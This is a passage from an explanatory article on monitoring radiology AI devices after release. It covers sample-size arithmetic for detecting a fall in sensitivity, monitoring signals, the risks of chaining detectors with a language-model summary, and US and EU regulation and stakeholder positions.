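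The public data are rarely enough to answer either question. Ren and colleagues sorted problems into standard categories, and the most common among recalled devices were how people used the device (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). None of these categories identifies the component at fault. Hardware is a further complication, since 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only products.

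*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that adverse-event reports seldom separate the AI from hardware, data transfer, workflow and user errors, and that records only incompletely link software versions to later adverse events. It cites an analysis in which 44.9% of authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. Without a version number, nobody can tell whether such an update caused a fault or fixed it.

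### How long it takes to detect a fall in sensitivity

The hospital with the new scanners could measure sensitivity itself. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of patients with confirmed bleeding that it needs is

[(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 253.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the size of the fall. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital has to scan about 12,650 patients to find 253 with bleeding. This takes more than a year, during which the software misses about 13 more patients than it would have before the fall. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only 69 confirmed cases, or about 3,450 patients.

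Testing every month instead of once brings back the problem of multiplicity. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the software hasn't changed. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) recommends statistical process control, a method from manufacturing in which the hospital would investigate when a result is several standard deviations from its historical average, or when several results in a row fall on the same side of that average.

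Hospitals can also pool their data. If ten hospitals of this size all had the same fall in sensitivity, together they would have enough cases to detect it in about five and a half weeks. But if just one had bought the new scanners, the pooled sensitivity would fall only from 90% to 89.5%. Detecting that would take about 22,600 confirmed cases, or more than nine years. A shared database therefore has to compare hospitals with each other as well as combine their data.

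All these calculations require knowing which patients had bleeding. Hospitals usually take this from the radiologists' reports, which can leave out some of the cases the software missed. Suppose the software now flags 85 of 100 patients with bleeding, and radiologists who have come to trust it overlook five of the other 15. The reports then show only 95 patients with bleeding, so sensitivity appears to be 89.5% (85 out of 95) rather than 85%, and almost none of the fall is visible in the data.

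If no radiologist reads the scans that the software calls normal, there are no reports to compare its results with. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), an article on British practice, suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. This check is sound but slow, because it takes many re-reads to detect a fall in sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 "normal" results would contain about two missed patients at a sensitivity of 90% and about three at 85%.

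### Faster signals from each component

Some warning signs can be tracked in every patient because they do not depend on a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose the bleeding software has a quality checker that normally rejects 3% of scans, and the new scanners raise this to 6%. With the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection, the hospital needs only about 257 scans, or about eight days, to notice the change.

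Comparing two models' results is much better at revealing false alarms than missed disease, unless the hospital looks separately at patients whose disease has been confirmed. If the hospital runs a second bleeding detector, the two might normally disagree on 40 of every 1,000 scans. A fall in the first detector's sensitivity from 90% to 85% would add at most one disagreement, which nobody would notice among the other 40. If its false alarms doubled from 5% to 10% of healthy patients, there could be up to 49 more disagreements. To detect the fall in sensitivity, the hospital would need to look separately at patients whose bleeding the radiologist has confirmed.

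| Signal | What it can reveal quickly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans rejected | A faulty scanner or poorly trained operator | A detector that gets worse on accepted scans |
| Drift in inputs, such as image brightness or patients' ages | New equipment or a different group of patients | New diagnostic criteria for the same images |
| Disagreement between models | A sudden change in one model | Errors that both models make; a few extra missed patients |
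| Scans sent compared with results returned | Routing failures and crashes | Wrong results that arrive on time |
| How often clinicians override a result | Errors that users recognise | Errors that users accept |
| Version of each component | An update that coincides with a problem | A change that leaves the version name the same |

These signals mainly show where to look for problems. They don't measure harm, and some changes in inputs do no damage. RSNA advises hospitals to check first for causes outside the model, which it considers far more common than a model that no longer suits its data. It gives the example of a new scanner whose image labels confuse the software that prepares the images. Retraining or replacing the detector would not fix that software.

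### When a hospital joins tools together

Suppose the hospital adds separately authorised detectors for skull fractures and strokes, each from a different company. It then connects a general-purpose language model that turns all three results into a short paragraph for the emergency doctor.

Each manufacturer is responsible for its own device when the hospital uses it as intended. No manufacturer has to show that the combination is safe unless it designed its product to work with the others. In the United States, the hospital might not have to show the FDA that the combination is safe either. Device law would not normally cover a shared worklist that only displays the three results unchanged.

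The language model is harder to classify. The FDA's non-binding January 2026 guidance on decision support gives the example of software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's findings, including a diagnostic recommendation for a professional to review. Lotter, an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, says the previous version of the guidance would have treated this software as a regulated device. But unlike the software in the example, the hospital's model works from detector outputs that nobody has checked. The hospital would be in a stronger position if the radiologist confirmed those outputs before the language model received them.

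That order would also be safer. The bleeding detector is a triage device, so the absence of an alert only means that it has not moved the scan forward. A language model could easily turn this into "no bleeding". Suppose routing faults keep 2% of scans from reaching the detector, and it misses 10% of the bleeds on the rest. Out of 1,000 patients with bleeding, 20 scans would never arrive and the detector would miss another 98. The doctor would then read "no bleeding" in the summaries for 118 patients, although the detector never produced that finding.

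US law does not require licensed practitioners to register as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. In non-binding guidance on software, the FDA applies the same idea to a doctor who shares an app within a group practice, but not to one who promotes it to doctors elsewhere. The exemption refers to practitioners, so it's unclear how far it protects a large hospital company. A hospital that sells its summary tool to other hospitals would have little basis for claiming it.

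European law is more explicit. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that could affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that presents the absence of a triage alert as a negative diagnosis could be changing the intended purpose, even if it doesn't alter any of the detectors. From August 2028, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will also take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

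A European hospital may be able to use the exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The device does not need a CE mark, but it must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital needs a suitable quality system and documentation, and must publish a declaration about the device. It cannot make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. It must also show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, which becomes harder once a company sells a similar summary tool with a CE mark.

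After a serious incident, the hospital's records may be the only way to find the cause. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026), a case study of software for prostate scans, advises radiology teams to preserve the scans, the AI outputs and the heatmaps, to document the effect on the patient, and to avoid local fixes during the investigation. A hospital that has combined tools itself should also keep the language model's version, instructions and original text, because no device manufacturer will have them.

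### What professional guidance asks of hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is voluntary and sets no accreditation standards. It recommends that hospitals put somebody in charge of AI, check how tools perform locally, and keep monitoring them in proportion to their risk. It also encourages confidential reporting of AI safety events, which could include the renamed protocol even if no patient was harmed. The two organisations planned to add playbooks and a voluntary certification.

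Radiologists have more specific standards. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The ICE Community describes it as the first of its kind. It is a professional standard, not a law, but the college intended it as the basis for a future accreditation programme.

In its comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) describes how some institutions introduce a new model over three to six months. They first run it on cases with known answers, then try it on a limited number of current patients, and finally release it to all users. Each new version needs another assessment, and the hospital should record the version so it can interpret any later change in performance. The same approach would suit tools that a hospital has combined itself, if staff tested both the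 models and the connections between them.

The college also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with radiologists' final reports. It tracks model versions and inputs, and lets a hospital compare its results with those of other hospitals. The hospital removes patients' identities before it sends any data, and the images stay at the hospital. The registry's software platform was active at 2,321 facilities in December 2025, but it also serves other programmes, so fewer facilities probably use it to monitor AI.

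The registry works best for findings that a radiologist would mention in a report. The college acknowledges that radiologists cannot easily verify measurements, and that a risk score may prove right or wrong only years later. If a hospital combines tools, the registry could show whether the bleeding detector's results still match the final reports, but not whether the language model described those results correctly.

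### What health-record suppliers must disclose

A hospital needs to know how a model was built before it can recognise conditions that the model does not suit. From January 2025, a 2024 federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to make 31 facts available about each predictive model they supply as part of it. These include the model's purpose, training data, uses to avoid, test results and update schedule.

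The rule covers only models that the record supplier provides, not a detector or language model that the hospital chose and connected itself. In December 2025 the health department proposed to abolish the disclosure requirement as part of a wider reduction in the rules for health-record software. The requirement remains in force unless the department adopts a final rule abolishing it, but the proposal is a reason hospitals should not depend on this source. They can ask all their suppliers for the same facts in their purchase contracts.

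### Who should do the monitoring, and who should pay

The FDA raised many of these problems in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), published on 30 September. The document is neither draft nor final guidance and has no legal force. The agency noted that companies test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked how people measure performance in practice, what data they use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. None of the questions dealt specifically with devices that contain several models.

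AdvaMed, which represents device companies, argued that the quality regulation already provides strong mechanisms and that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation. MedTech Dive reported that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association said locked models may carry less risk and not need monitoring. That argument does not account for the most common problems RSNA describes. The bleeding detector was locked, but its sensitivity still fell as the scanners changed.

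Hospitals want monitoring but say that suppliers must be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association's reply, *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), says that staff often cannot see inside a product well enough to find its flaws. It adds that some rural and other small hospitals lack the people and money for continuous monitoring and that, as a result, many of them have not adopted AI tools. The association asks the FDA to set monitoring standards for suppliers and to add AI-specific fields to adverse-event reports. The American College of Surgeons also wanted suppliers to do the monitoring.

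The hospitals' objection is fair for a product they use as supplied. The manufacturer can spread the cost of monitoring across all the hospitals that buy the product. But it usually can't see the final diagnosis, so the hospital still has to provide data. The manufacturer could reasonably pay for the analysis, while the hospital sends the results it already records. The American College of Radiology proposes something close to this, asking the FDA to count participation in a registry towards a manufacturer's monitoring commitments. The college runs such a registry and would benefit, but the proposal would also save small hospitals from building their own.

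The objection is much weaker for a combination that the hospital designed, because no supplier chose the connections or wrote the language model's instructions. The hospital association also asks the FDA to exempt decision-support tools from any monitoring standards. If the agency agreed, and the summary tool counted as decision support, manufacturers would monitor their detectors, but nobody would have to check the paragraph that the emergency doctor reads.

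Patients' groups wanted monitoring to cover harms that adverse-event reports leave out. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights organisation, listed extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan has changed as examples. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) asked for continuous monitoring and for institutions to share data, according to AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025).

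It is also unclear whether the FDA has the power to require all this. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave the agency 90 days after its 2026 budget became law to report which legal changes it would need to oversee the performance of AI devices after release. In April 2026 the FDA denied a request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, partly because of the limitations of monitoring after release, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.
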